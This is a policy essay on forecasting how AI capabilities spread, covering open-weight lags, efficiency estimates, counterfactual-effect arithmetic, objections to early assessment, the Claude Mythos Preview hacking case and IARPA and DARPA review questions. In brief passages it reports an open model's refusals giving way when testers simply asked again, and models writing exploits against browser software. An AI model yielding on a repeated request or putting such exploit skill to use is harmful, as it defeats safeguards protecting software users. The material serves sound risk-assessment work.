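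Some of what the lag leaves out makes it overstate the wait. At list prices, AISI's longest test runs cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An actor with little money may therefore gain more from the arrival of a cheap open model than from the original's release. AISI also found that the open models' safeguards hardly hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but attempted them when the testers asked again.

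An actor may not need to match the frontier. If a two-year-old model is good enough for a particular fraud, someone planning that fraud does not have to wait for newer capabilities to spread.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

An actor who cannot use anyone else's finished model has to wait until training one becomes affordable (the access effect). The wait depends on *g*, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. The best-known estimate of *g*, from Ho et al. (2024), is about 3. It covers 2012 to 2023 and excludes post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner.

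*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, covers 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of capability levels, its author listed the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. By these lines, the compute needed fell by a factor of between about 2 and 30,000 a year, depending on the level, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60. Some of the lines had only two points. Taking other evidence into account, the author estimates a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

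One critic objected that models such as Grok 3, whose developer had used enormous amounts of compute, made later models look efficient by comparison. The author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 and still got 44 and 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. His other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may have had more practice on the benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Ho and Denain's group had tried nearly the same method in an appendix, got results from 2 to 400 with a median of about 10, and called the method unreliable.

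Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, which range from 1.1 to 300. Its author guesses 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy. One critic had argued that the growth rates in one of the author's own papers could be up to nine times too high.

### A worked example

Suppose the first developer spends B₀ on training and a follower can spend B. After *t* years the cost of the capability has fallen to B₀/gᵗ, so the follower can afford it when B₀/gᵗ = B, which gives

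t = ln(B₀/B) / ln(g).

A follower with 1% of the original budget waits ln(100)/ln(*g*) years. That is 4.2 years if *g* is 3, 2.6 if it is 6, 2.0 if it is 10, 1.7 if it is 16 and 1.1 if it is 60. MIRI's full range for *g*, 2 to 200, gives waits from 6.6 years down to about ten months.

The formula holds the price of compute constant. If chips also delivered 40% more computation per dollar each year, a made-up but plausible figure, the 4.2 years would fall to 3.2.

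A correction in the other direction may be larger. The formula assumes that small and large developers benefit equally from better methods, but experiments by the research group MIT FutureTech suggest they don't. The group compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. According to Epoch's review, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a very small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. The group's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations like this, which help more at larger scale. A follower with 1% of the budget might therefore have a *g* well below the published one. This evidence is limited, since the researchers extrapolated from runs at least 100,000 times smaller than a frontier run.

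Part of *g* also depends on the first developer. Distillation lets a follower train with less compute, and MIRI deliberately includes it in *g*. Epoch's review cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original's ability with about 3% of the training compute. An assessor who uses a *g* of 16 or 60 to argue that others would soon have built the capability anyway may be counting compute savings that would not exist if nobody had built the original.

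Now add a second route. Suppose someone publishes a comparable open-weight model four months after the first developer finishes. The follower can have the capability in four months, whether *g* is 3 or 60. It would still be better off downloading the model if the lag were ten months, since even at a *g* of 60 it would have to wait more than 13 months to train its own. In general, actor *i* gets the capability at

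Tᵢ = the smallest value of (tᵣ + sᵢᵣ) over all routes *r*,

where tᵣ is the date at which the route opens and sᵢᵣ is the time the actor needs to make use of it. If this follower needed three months to prepare, as in Cottier's estimate for BLOOM, it would have the capability after seven. An assessor who has found a fast route need not spend much effort on estimating *g*. It becomes important when nobody is likely to publish a comparable model, for example because the capability depends on private biological data.

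### From lag to counterfactual effect

A short lag does not by itself mean that an investment does much to spread a capability. What matters is how much earlier each actor gets access because of the investment. If Tᵢ⁰ is actor *i*'s date without the investment, Tᵢ¹ the date with it, and vᵢ the expected benefit (or, if negative, harm) from each month of access, then the counterfactual effect is

the sum over all actors of (Tᵢ⁰ − Tᵢ¹) · vᵢ.

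In this example with invented numbers, a funder is considering an AI agent that finds software flaws and would be ready in month 0. If the funder refuses, another laboratory will have an equivalent in month 6. An open-weight version follows four months after whichever comes first. Software maintainers and an intelligence service need one month to start using it, and extortion gangs need three. The intelligence service will finish its own agent in month 8 either way.

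| Actor | Access with funding | Access without | Months gained | Value per month | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | Month 5 | Month 11 | 6 | +$3 million | +$18 million |
| Extortion gangs | Month 7 | Month 13 | 6 | −$2 million | −$12 million |
| Intelligence service | Month 5 | Month 8 | 3 | −$1.5 million | −$4.5 million |
| Total | | | | | +$1.5 million |

The open-weight lag has little effect on this result. If it were ten months instead of four, the maintainers and gangs would still gain six months each, because the lag would apply with or without the funding. Only the intelligence service's row would change, to zero, since its own agent would be ready first. The result depends more on the six-month gap between the funded project and the next laboratory, which none of the measurements above provide. The closest evidence is from Ho and colleagues, who found the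 ten best models so close together that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were probably within a few months of one another. Funding any one of them would therefore advance access only briefly. But funding a project that no rival is pursuing could advance everyone's access by years.

The total would turn negative if the gangs did $2.3 million of harm a month instead of $2 million, and nobody can estimate criminal harm that precisely. Timing also matters. A month in which attackers have the agent and maintainers have not yet repaired anything is much worse than a month a year later, so an assessor should consider who gets access first as well as the total.

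Commey's assumed rates for finding a substitute imply average waits of about 13 months for sophisticated adversaries and 17 for defenders, both longer than any open-weight lag in the table. Either the assumed rates are too low, or a model that matches another's benchmark scores is often an inadequate substitute in practice.

### How forecasts have fared

Simple extrapolation of general capability has worked well over short periods. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year on their scale, or about 12.6 points a year on Epoch's index, using GPT-4 and GPT-5 to convert between the scales. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, so the trend implied about 159 by late April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored 159.4. This is a rough check over less than nine months, and Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in. Extending the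 same trend to October 2028 gives AI systems that can complete tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it does not account for what drives the trend.

Individual skills improve less regularly than general capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The large jumps in hacking of April 2026 came soon afterwards. Extrapolating Epoch's index would have predicted the general level of GPT-5.5 Pro about right, but not the jump in hacking. This is a problem for assessors, who usually need a forecast for one dangerous skill.

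Experts have also had to revise their estimates of efficiency a great deal. After a quick analysis, MIRI's author raised his from 3 to 20 and wrote that he should have known the old figure was too low because it covered only part of training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations in training. He then predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³, with an 80% range from a tenth of that to ten times as much. His critic predicted 3 × 10²³, with a somewhat narrower range.

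The date has passed, but the index has changed. The best closed model scored only 60 on the version that yaroslavvb used in June 2026, so a score of 65 no longer means what it did. To settle the prediction fairly, someone would have to run new models on the old tests and find a credible estimate of their training compute. Assessors who want anyone to be able to check their forecasts later should choose a test that somebody will keep unchanged.

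Forecasts of when a particular group will gain a particular capability seem to be rare. Cottier's forecast about publication gave only the direction of a change, which is easier to predict than its date.

### Scoring frameworks

Nuclear analysts have been trying for longer to turn judgements about spread into scores. Two parts of the US Department of Energy asked the National Academies whether this helped, and the National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) concluded that it largely did not. A fuel cycle is the series of steps from enriching uranium to disposing of waste, and a state could divert material for weapons at several of them.

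The committee examined six frameworks that rate how well a fuel cycle resists this. Most work in roughly the same way. Analysts divide the cycle into steps, experts rate the barriers at each step, and a formula weights and combines the ratings. In one illustration, experts would rate ten barriers at each of 15 steps. The barriers include how hard the material is to handle and how likely inspectors are to notice a diversion. The formula could then reduce the 150 ratings to a single number.

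The National Research Council found that this kind of score looks like the output of an objective model and hides the opinions it is based on. None of the six frameworks explained how analysts had chosen their experts. Some collected opinions by questionnaire, so the experts never had to defend their ratings to one another. Most did not carry uncertainty through to the result, and only two reported how the result changed when some ratings changed. None could assess a particular country's motives.

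Officials rarely used the results. The committee asked repeatedly for examples of a framework influencing a decision and received two. In one, the assessment compared several fuel cycles but did not recommend any, while a separate report prepared at the same time named the department's preferred option. Officials told the committee they did not want to depend on a single combined figure and worried that a framework might replace their own judgment. They also said the frameworks had not revealed any problems they didn't already know about.

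The committee saw some value in the frameworks, which helped analysts compare designs consistently and see where safeguards would do the most good. Officials in other fields found similar tools useful when they took part in the analysis. But the committee thought a detailed assessment was hard to justify for decisions about early research. It recommended first asking a few broad questions about whether a proposed fuel cycle would be clearly better or worse than the existing one, then adding detail at later milestones as the design became firmer.

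The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is imperfect. Nuclear analysts could rely on physical constants, such as how quickly a material decays, while AI assessors have nothing as stable. But states have rarely acquired nuclear weapons and have done so in secret, while AI researchers can observe dozens of models catching up with others every year. AI assessors therefore have better evidence about timing than nuclear analysts had, but no better evidence about intent. A framework that combined timing and intent in one score would hide this difference in evidence.

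### What an assessor can defend

Ranges are defensible if the assessor says which measurement they come from. For open weights, a reasonable forecast is "four to ten months after release, if hacking skill spreads as general capability has." It would be unreasonable to name a specific month, such as "August 2027", or to shorten the lag because of a recent trend, since the published trends conflict.

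Some predictions about order are more certain than any of the predicted dates. For every value of *g* up to 200, a follower with 1% of the budget will get a capability sooner by downloading a comparable model within ten months than by training one. The assessor can say this without deciding whether MIRI or its critic is right, and can likewise say that customers of a hosted service will have the capability before people who wait for open weights. A claim about the order of harms is much harder to defend because the assessor must judge what each group wants.

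An estimate of the counterfactual effect is worth giving if readers can see every row and change the numbers, but the total is not worth giving on its own. In the example above, changing one guess by 15% reversed the sign of the total.

For the rest, assessors can use triggers, which are observable events that would change the assessment. For a hacking agent, the trigger might be an open-weight model getting past the point in AISI's simulated network where GLM-5.2 stalled. For an unpublished capability, it might be a credible report that the training cost has fallen below $10 million. Assessors then don't have to guess when the event will happen, but somebody has to keep running the test.

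## Is it worth assessing spread before a capability exists?

Early assessment is worthwhile if the funder can still change something important and a rough forecast would help it choose. Most large AI projects probably meet both conditions. But refusing to fund a project rarely stops the capability from appearing, so the funder's useful choices are mostly about security, defensive work and preparation. Several common objections to early assessment are objections to cancelling projects, and they are much weaker when cancellation is only one of several options.

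### Why start early?

A mistake about release can be permanent, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that for dangerous technologies in general, destroying capabilities and suppressing know-how may be much harder than preventing their spread. He wants governments to create standing institutions that anticipate new technologies, because governments react slowly. In December 2021, after eight years of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, they barely agreed on ten more days of discussion. Open-weight models follow closed ones by about four to ten months, which leaves no time for negotiations like that.

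Early choices are also easier to change. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States introduced them in the 1960s, when the weapons and the routines around them already existed. Officers resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A laboratory could expect similar resistance if it restricted access to a model's weights after hundreds of engineers had got used to copying them. The restriction would be much easier to impose before hiring the engineers.

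Finally, a funder can influence the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up technologies that reduce risks relative to those that increase them, which Sandberg calls differential technology development. A risk-reducing technology may make the dangerous one safer, protect people from it, or do the same job in its place. For example, powerful quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption, so the NSA, Google and others are trying to get resistant encryption into use before such computers arrive.

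Suppose that in month 12 extortion gangs will have an AI agent for finding software flaws, but hospitals won't be able to repair their systems quickly until month 18. The hospitals are then exposed for six months. Either bringing the repairs forward or delaying the gangs by four months would cut this to two. But one funder can pay for better repairs by itself, while delaying the gangs would require the cooperation of everyone who might build such an agent.

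### Danzig on superiority and security

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, addressed a similar problem in *Technology Roulette* (2018), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He accepts that the American military has good reasons to seek technological superiority over its opponents, but denies that superiority is the same as security.

Danzig argues that new technologies that are complex, opaque and interact with one another will malfunction, behave in ways their designers did not expect, and give saboteurs openings. Technological superiority helps to deter deliberate attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Other countries usually acquire a new technology soon after its inventor does, and Danzig expects many of them to have lower safety standards than the United States and to spend less on safety. An American invention can therefore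 lead to an accident in a foreign laboratory, and if the accident releases a pathogen or a computer virus, the harm may reach the United States.

Danzig does not recommend giving up the pursuit of superiority. He recommends that the military:

- plan for accidents and sabotage as seriously as it plans for attacks;
- design systems so that failures do less damage and people can recover from them, since adding control after everyone depends on a technology is extremely costly and may be impossible;
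- work with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans, norms and treaties.

He thinks that keeping "humans in the loop", so that a person supervises each operation, helps little and will help less over time.

Danzig's claim that proliferation "almost invariably" follows closely on innovation is too strong. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb four years after the United States, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Sandberg attributes the slow spread partly to difficult engineering, which let governments restrict materials and key components. The claim fits AI models much better, given how quickly open-weight models have caught up.

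He also holds that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of losing control. That is a reason not to put a probability on disaster, but a funder can still ask who else will have a technology and design it with them in mind.

### Someone else will build it anyway

The most general version of this objection is Bostrom's conjecture of technology completion, that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg mentions Charles Babbage, who envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

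Even if the conjecture is true, the wait for a capability can be long. In Babbage's case it was about 170 years. A funder needs to know whether refusing would delay a capability by two months or ten years, and who could prepare in the meantime, and neither can be worked out from the conjecture. Sandberg accepts the conjecture as a serious possibility but still argues that the order of arrival matters, because many technologies develop slowly and independently and could easily have come in a different order. He suggests that if vaccines had existed before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World.

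History does give some reason to doubt that refusing to fund a capability will stop it. Since 1996, the US Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but private donors kept funding embryonic stem cell research, several states also funded it, and the field continued in the United States and abroad. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code was easy to copy. On the other hand, governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in them appears to have remained low.

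Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. The incentives to build frontier AI are strong and several developers are competing, so a ban would face serious obstacles. But training still requires an enormous data centre, and any control this infrastructure allows is greatest before training ends, which is a reason to assess spread early.

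Competition also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of ten well-meaning developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 30 developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 79%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Sharing assessments can reduce the danger by helping developers make better judgements before they decide. The same arithmetic helps defensive work, since only one funder has to recognise that a project is worth paying for.

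### Early knowledge is too thin

The sociologist of technology David Collingridge described a dilemma that any early assessment faces. When a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Sandberg adds that the people with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most.

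Experts have badly misjudged technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that did not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

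Sandberg thinks forecasting is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. Anyone who understood the energy in a nuclear reaction could foresee that a nuclear bomb would be more destructive than a conventional one. Similarly, once language models wrote passable text, people could foresee that better ones would write better scams.

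An agent built to find software flaws meets the first condition, because its purpose is also what makes it dangerous. Assessors can be fairly sure that criminals would want it, even if they can't predict when criminals will get it. A grant for research on the mathematics of neural networks may meet none of the conditions, and an assessor who listed its possible dangers would mostly be guessing.

Waiting for better knowledge does not resolve the dilemma, because changing course becomes harder later. A funder can instead release money in stages and ask for a new forecast before each payment, so that it learns as the work proceeds, while it still has some influence.

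### Delay hands the lead to rivals

If one country's laboratories stop to write assessments and another's do not, the second country may gain an advantage. People who worry about this can cite Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which calls the arrival of strong AI hacking skills another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) took the opposite view, that the greater danger for each country was that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Both dangers could be real, since a lead may be valuable and the fear of losing it may cause recklessness.

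How far an assessment sets a laboratory back in this competition depends on whether work stops while assessors write it. The leading laboratories are probably within a few months of one another, so a three-month pause could erase a laboratory's entire lead. An assessor who works while the funder negotiates the contract and reserves computing time might cause no delay.

The argument for funding a capability to get ahead of a rival also depends on a forecast of spread. It holds only if the rival won't have the capability soon afterwards. If the rival can steal the weights within weeks, or distil the model through ordinary accounts, the investment may help the rival more than the investor. Anyone seeking money to gain a lead should therefore be able to say how long the lead will last, which is a large part of a diffusion assessment.

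### Wide access is the best defence

Some critics would let capabilities spread because defenders need them too. Controls often burden law-abiding users more than criminals, who may get the capability anyway while a hospital or a volunteer programmer goes without it. Sandberg observes, for example, that drug laws drastically reduced scientific research on illegal drugs, yet people still widely make and use them after decades of enforcement. Secrecy and licensing can also concentrate a powerful technology in a few companies and governments, which is itself dangerous.

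In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations describes some benefits of openness. A European Commission study estimated that open science adds €65 to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another study projected that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. These figures cover science and software in general, and the Centre concedes that evidence on open-weight AI specifically is limited. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny finds safety problems more thoroughly than their own tests do.

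The case for wide access is strong where defenders can act quickly on what they learn, but much weaker where protection takes years or may not exist, as with some biological agents. Even if everyone should eventually have a capability, it matters whether hospitals or extortion gangs get it first. The claim that wide access is the best defence therefore depends on a forecast of how the capability will spread. An assessor may well conclude that wide access is best, and the funder should then pay to spread the capability faster.

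### The assessment becomes a guide for imitators

A document that describes the cheapest route to a dangerous capability could help the people its authors worry about. A public assessment might also show rivals that a funder takes an idea seriously, as public demonstrations of GPT-3 did for large language models.

Most of a diffusion assessment covers recipients, timing and safeguards, so it need not contain such help. A funder can keep other parts confidential. Secrecy can be effective. Under a US law of 1952, the government can order inventors to keep a patent application secret if disclosure would harm national security, and Sandberg reports that such orders seem to have kept technologies out of public hands. But the orders also reduced later inventions and commercial use, even after the government had lifted them.

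Confidential documents can also leak. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview through a badly configured publishing system about two weeks before announcing it.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the assessors were honest or competent. Anthropic partly solved this problem for unrepaired software flaws by publishing a cryptographic hash of each flaw's details. A hash is a short code that is computed from a text but doesn't reveal it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details haven't changed. A funder could do the same with the confidential part of an assessment, so that people could eventually compare the original forecast with what happened.

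### Abilities nobody commissioned: Claude Mythos Preview

A funder that pays for a flaw-finding agent knows what capability it wants, but a company that trains a general model for better reasoning and coding may also get dangerous abilities. Older technologies mostly did not raise this difficulty. Sandberg himself expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often both good and bad.

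Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good test. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model and attributes its strength in cybersecurity to its broader skill with software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour review, for the first time, before giving staff wide access on 24 February, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems.

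Testing then showed a leap in hacking skill. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write programs to exploit them, without human help. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process through 21 of them. No other model did so with the same tools, though one succeeded twice with its developer's private tools.

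Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, but the academics who built that test checked the results. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that outside experts agreed the capabilities mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims.

An assessor could certainly have foreseen at least the direction of this a year earlier. AISI, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly, and it had been tracking that improvement since 2023. Anthropic also had a warning from simulated thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The amount its models could steal was doubling roughly every month.

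The size and date of the jump would have been much harder to predict. Progress on Anthropic's index of general capability sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. Anthropic's researchers had expected the growth in simulated thefts to level off eventually, but it accelerated.

#### Limited access and the expected catch-up

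Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

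The limits were not perfect. *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), by the consultancy SingerLewak, mentions a report that someone had gained unauthorised access through an outside vendor. Anthropic had not named the vendor by the end of April.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to actors who were not committed to using them safely. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for limited release. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027.

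Anthropic has been widening access itself. It released the next model in two forms, offering Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that customers of Anthropic's security product could use Mythos 5. By September, Anthropic let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws but still blocked other risky uses. In October, it created three levels of access for security professionals.

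#### What could an early assessment have changed?

Assessing spread beforehand probably would not have changed whether Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to train it, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model behind April's jump in hacking skill, the same month. If Anthropic had refused to train Mythos Preview, that might have delayed the jump by only weeks, and defenders would have lost a tool that found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A funder also could not have asked for the coding skill without the hacking skill, if Anthropic is right that one produces the other.

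An early assessment could have helped defenders prepare. They had about seven and a half months between the announcement and the earliest date in Cheng and colleagues' forecast, and Anthropic warned that securing the world's software might take years. If an assessment had led Anthropic to start organising defenders six months before the announcement, they would have had about thirteen and a half months, though without the model for the first six. They could have used the extra time to decide who would receive reports of flaws, hire people to write repairs and find ways to install them faster. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it still hoped to produce recommendations on subjects including disclosure, the sorting of reports and automated repair, and that work could have begun without Mythos Preview.

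Better tests could have come earlier too. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic released the model to its partners, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure its ability. Two harder tests appeared over about the next month. A funder that expected hacking skill to improve, without knowing by how much, could have paid for them a year in advance. It could also have asked for earlier work on safeguards, since Anthropic said it needed better ones before it could release such models widely. Anthropic may have started some of this work privately. But all of these measures would have been reasonable for a funder that correctly expected the improvement but was wrong about when it would come.

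### Which objections are fatal?

An early assessment is worth doing if

p · G > C,

where p is the chance that it changes a decision, G is the average gain when it does, and C is its cost, including any delay and any help it gives to imitators. For instance, an assessment that costs $300,000 and has a 5% chance of changing a decision has to produce an average gain of more than $6 million when it does. That seems plausible for a billion-dollar training run and implausible for a small grant.

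An objection defeats the assessment entirely only if it reduces p to nearly zero or makes C larger than any likely gain.

| Objection | When it is fatal | What it otherwise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else will build it | The funder can only accept or refuse, and the project would go ahead unchanged without it | Assessors estimate the delay from refusal and compare it with other options |
| Early knowledge is too thin | Nobody can name a likely capability, so every proposal would get the same forecast | Money arrives in stages, with a new forecast at each |
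| Delay helps rivals | Even a short assessment would cost more than it could gain | The assessment has a deadline and runs alongside other preparations |
| Wide access is the best defence | Never, since it is a forecast of what spread will do | Assessors count benefits and may recommend faster release |
| It guides imitators | The analysis would itself reveal a dangerous method, and the funder can't keep it secret | Sensitive parts stay confidential |
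| General training has unplanned results | No related skill has a measurable trend | Assessors cover groups of related skills and set test results that trigger a review |

The first two fatal cases do occur, but they are narrow. A foundation that supplies 1% of a laboratory's budget and cannot attach conditions has little use for its own assessment, and the same is true of a funder of basic mathematics. A company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a new frontier model is in neither position, because it controls the security, testing and release, and it can study how previous models improved.

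## How do research funders examine spread before they pay?

Before paying for a technology, several research funders already ask who else will obtain it, though most of them fund intelligence research, weapons or biology. The person seeking the money nearly always gives the first answers. The procedures differ mainly in who checks those answers, and there is little evidence that they have changed any projects.

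### IARPA's questions about leaks and rivals

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the 18 agencies of the US intelligence community. Its programme managers propose lines of research and must defend them to senior colleagues. They start from the Heilmeier questions, a list that DARPA and similar agencies use. A manager must explain what the programme is meant to do, how people do it today, what is new, who would care, what the risks are, how much money and time it needs, and how to tell whether it is succeeding.

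Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, thought the list was incomplete. He explains in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023) that it did not require managers to say whether someone else would do the work anyway or how opponents would respond to it. IARPA added six sets of questions, the last of which is about red teams, people who play the part of an opponent.

| What the manager has to answer | What the answer is for |
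|---|---|
| How long would a major rival country need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s need? | Estimating the lag for one strong actor and one weak one |
| If someone leaked, stole or copied the technology, would we regret having developed it? What advantage would last after a rival caught up? | Finding out whether the programme is worthwhile even if secrecy fails |
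| How might foreign intelligence services misread the programme, and how could we reduce that risk? | Avoiding a rival weapons programme that starts from a misunderstanding |
| Can we develop defences before the offensive capability, or alongside it? | Influencing which arrives first |
| Can we make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce? | Changing the design while that is still cheap |
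| Which red-team exercises would help to answer these questions, and whose criticism would you respect? | Getting the manager to name credible critics in advance |

The question about regret is the best known. While he was director of IARPA, Matheny told The Cipher Brief that the agency asked managers this question because nobody could be sure a technology would stay classified forever. Managers also had to say whether the technology had built-in safeguards that would still work after a leak, and whether its misuse could be catastrophic.

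A manager who would regret a leak does not necessarily have to drop the programme, since the leak may never happen. Suppose a technology is worth V to its owner if nobody steals it and causes a net loss of L if somebody does, and the chance of theft is p. Developing it is worthwhile if

(1 − p) · V > p · L.

Matheny suggests assuming that p is at least 10%, even for highly classified technology. At 10%, the programme is worthwhile unless L is more than nine times V, but at 50% it isn't worthwhile if L exceeds V at all. A developer that sells access to an AI model has to count distillation as well as theft, so its p could be well above 10%.

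IARPA's additions deal with opponents but leave out what difference the funding would make. Matheny does consider this informally. For example, he says an agency like IARPA should not fund a better phone camera, because companies will probably develop one within a year anyway.

IARPA also decided before each programme whether to keep it secret, by weighing the benefits of secrecy against its drawbacks. In a secret programme, IARPA can't use most academics, because they have no security clearance, and it can't offer a public prize or ask a crowd for solutions. Matheny says he sometimes expected secrecy to be clearly better, then did the calculation and found that its benefits were small and that the problem could not be solved in secret. An AI funder could make the same comparison before deciding whether to publish methods or weights.

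Agencies like IARPA usually hire independent research centres to test whether a programme works, and Matheny thinks these centres are honest enough to deliver bad news. The weak point was that the agencies rarely ask them to imagine stealing or defeating the technology, because managers are reluctant to see their own investment fail and red-teaming takes time and money. There seems to be no public record of IARPA refusing or redesigning a programme because of the six sets of questions. This is unsurprising for an intelligence agency, but it leaves the questions' effect unknown.

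### DARPA: what it asked for and what it adopted

In 2010 DARPA asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a way to handle the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of military research. The National Academies responded with *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014). "Readily available" refers to technologies with low barriers to entry. The National Academies committee was concerned that when more people can get a technology, they find more uses for it, and an analyst is less likely to foresee them all.

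The committee recommended that agencies screen every proposal. Applicants would describe the issues their research might raise, and an official would read the description but not be bound by it. The official would clear most proposals at this stage and send the rest for closer review, by outside experts if necessary. The reviewers could recommend refusing the project, slowing it down, changing it, or funding research on its effects alongside it.

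Agencies would then keep monitoring all their projects, including those they had cleared. The committee explained that a false alarm during screening does little damage because the closer review corrects it. If the official misses a real problem, only later monitoring can find it. The committee also wanted agencies to consult the public when necessary and to review the whole procedure from time to time.

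The committee expected the first assessments to be wrong in places. The National Academies say technology forecasts are usually inaccurate, and proposals for basic research often mention no application. But the committee thought that preparing for many possible problems helps an agency respond to the ones it did not predict.

The committee wanted a senior official to be accountable for the procedure so that it would not become a checklist. It described how companies in high-risk industries have a project's safety engineers report both to the project leader and to a manager outside the project, so that they can raise concerns even when the project leader would prefer they didn't. The committee left each agency to decide whether to copy this arrangement.

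It also argued that agencies should do this out of self-interest. DARPA's Policy Analysis Market was meant to predict political events by letting people trade on them. Critics objected that it might give someone a reason to commit terrorism, and the project ended before researchers had properly explored a method that had some scientific support.

#### The proposal to put numbers on misuse

In 2023 DARPA asked the public how it should assess these implications. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replied with *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), which is much closer to a diffusion assessment than the National Academies' framework. For each technology, forecasters would estimate:

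- the probability that an adversary misuses, steals or replicates it within a set time, given its complexity and the skills and resources an adversary would need;
- how much damage misuse would do.

Red teams and security experts would then review the numbers and the reasons for them. The institute also wanted managers to answer questions, based partly on IARPA's, about how quickly an adversary could develop the technology, how likely it was to spread and which risks were acceptable.

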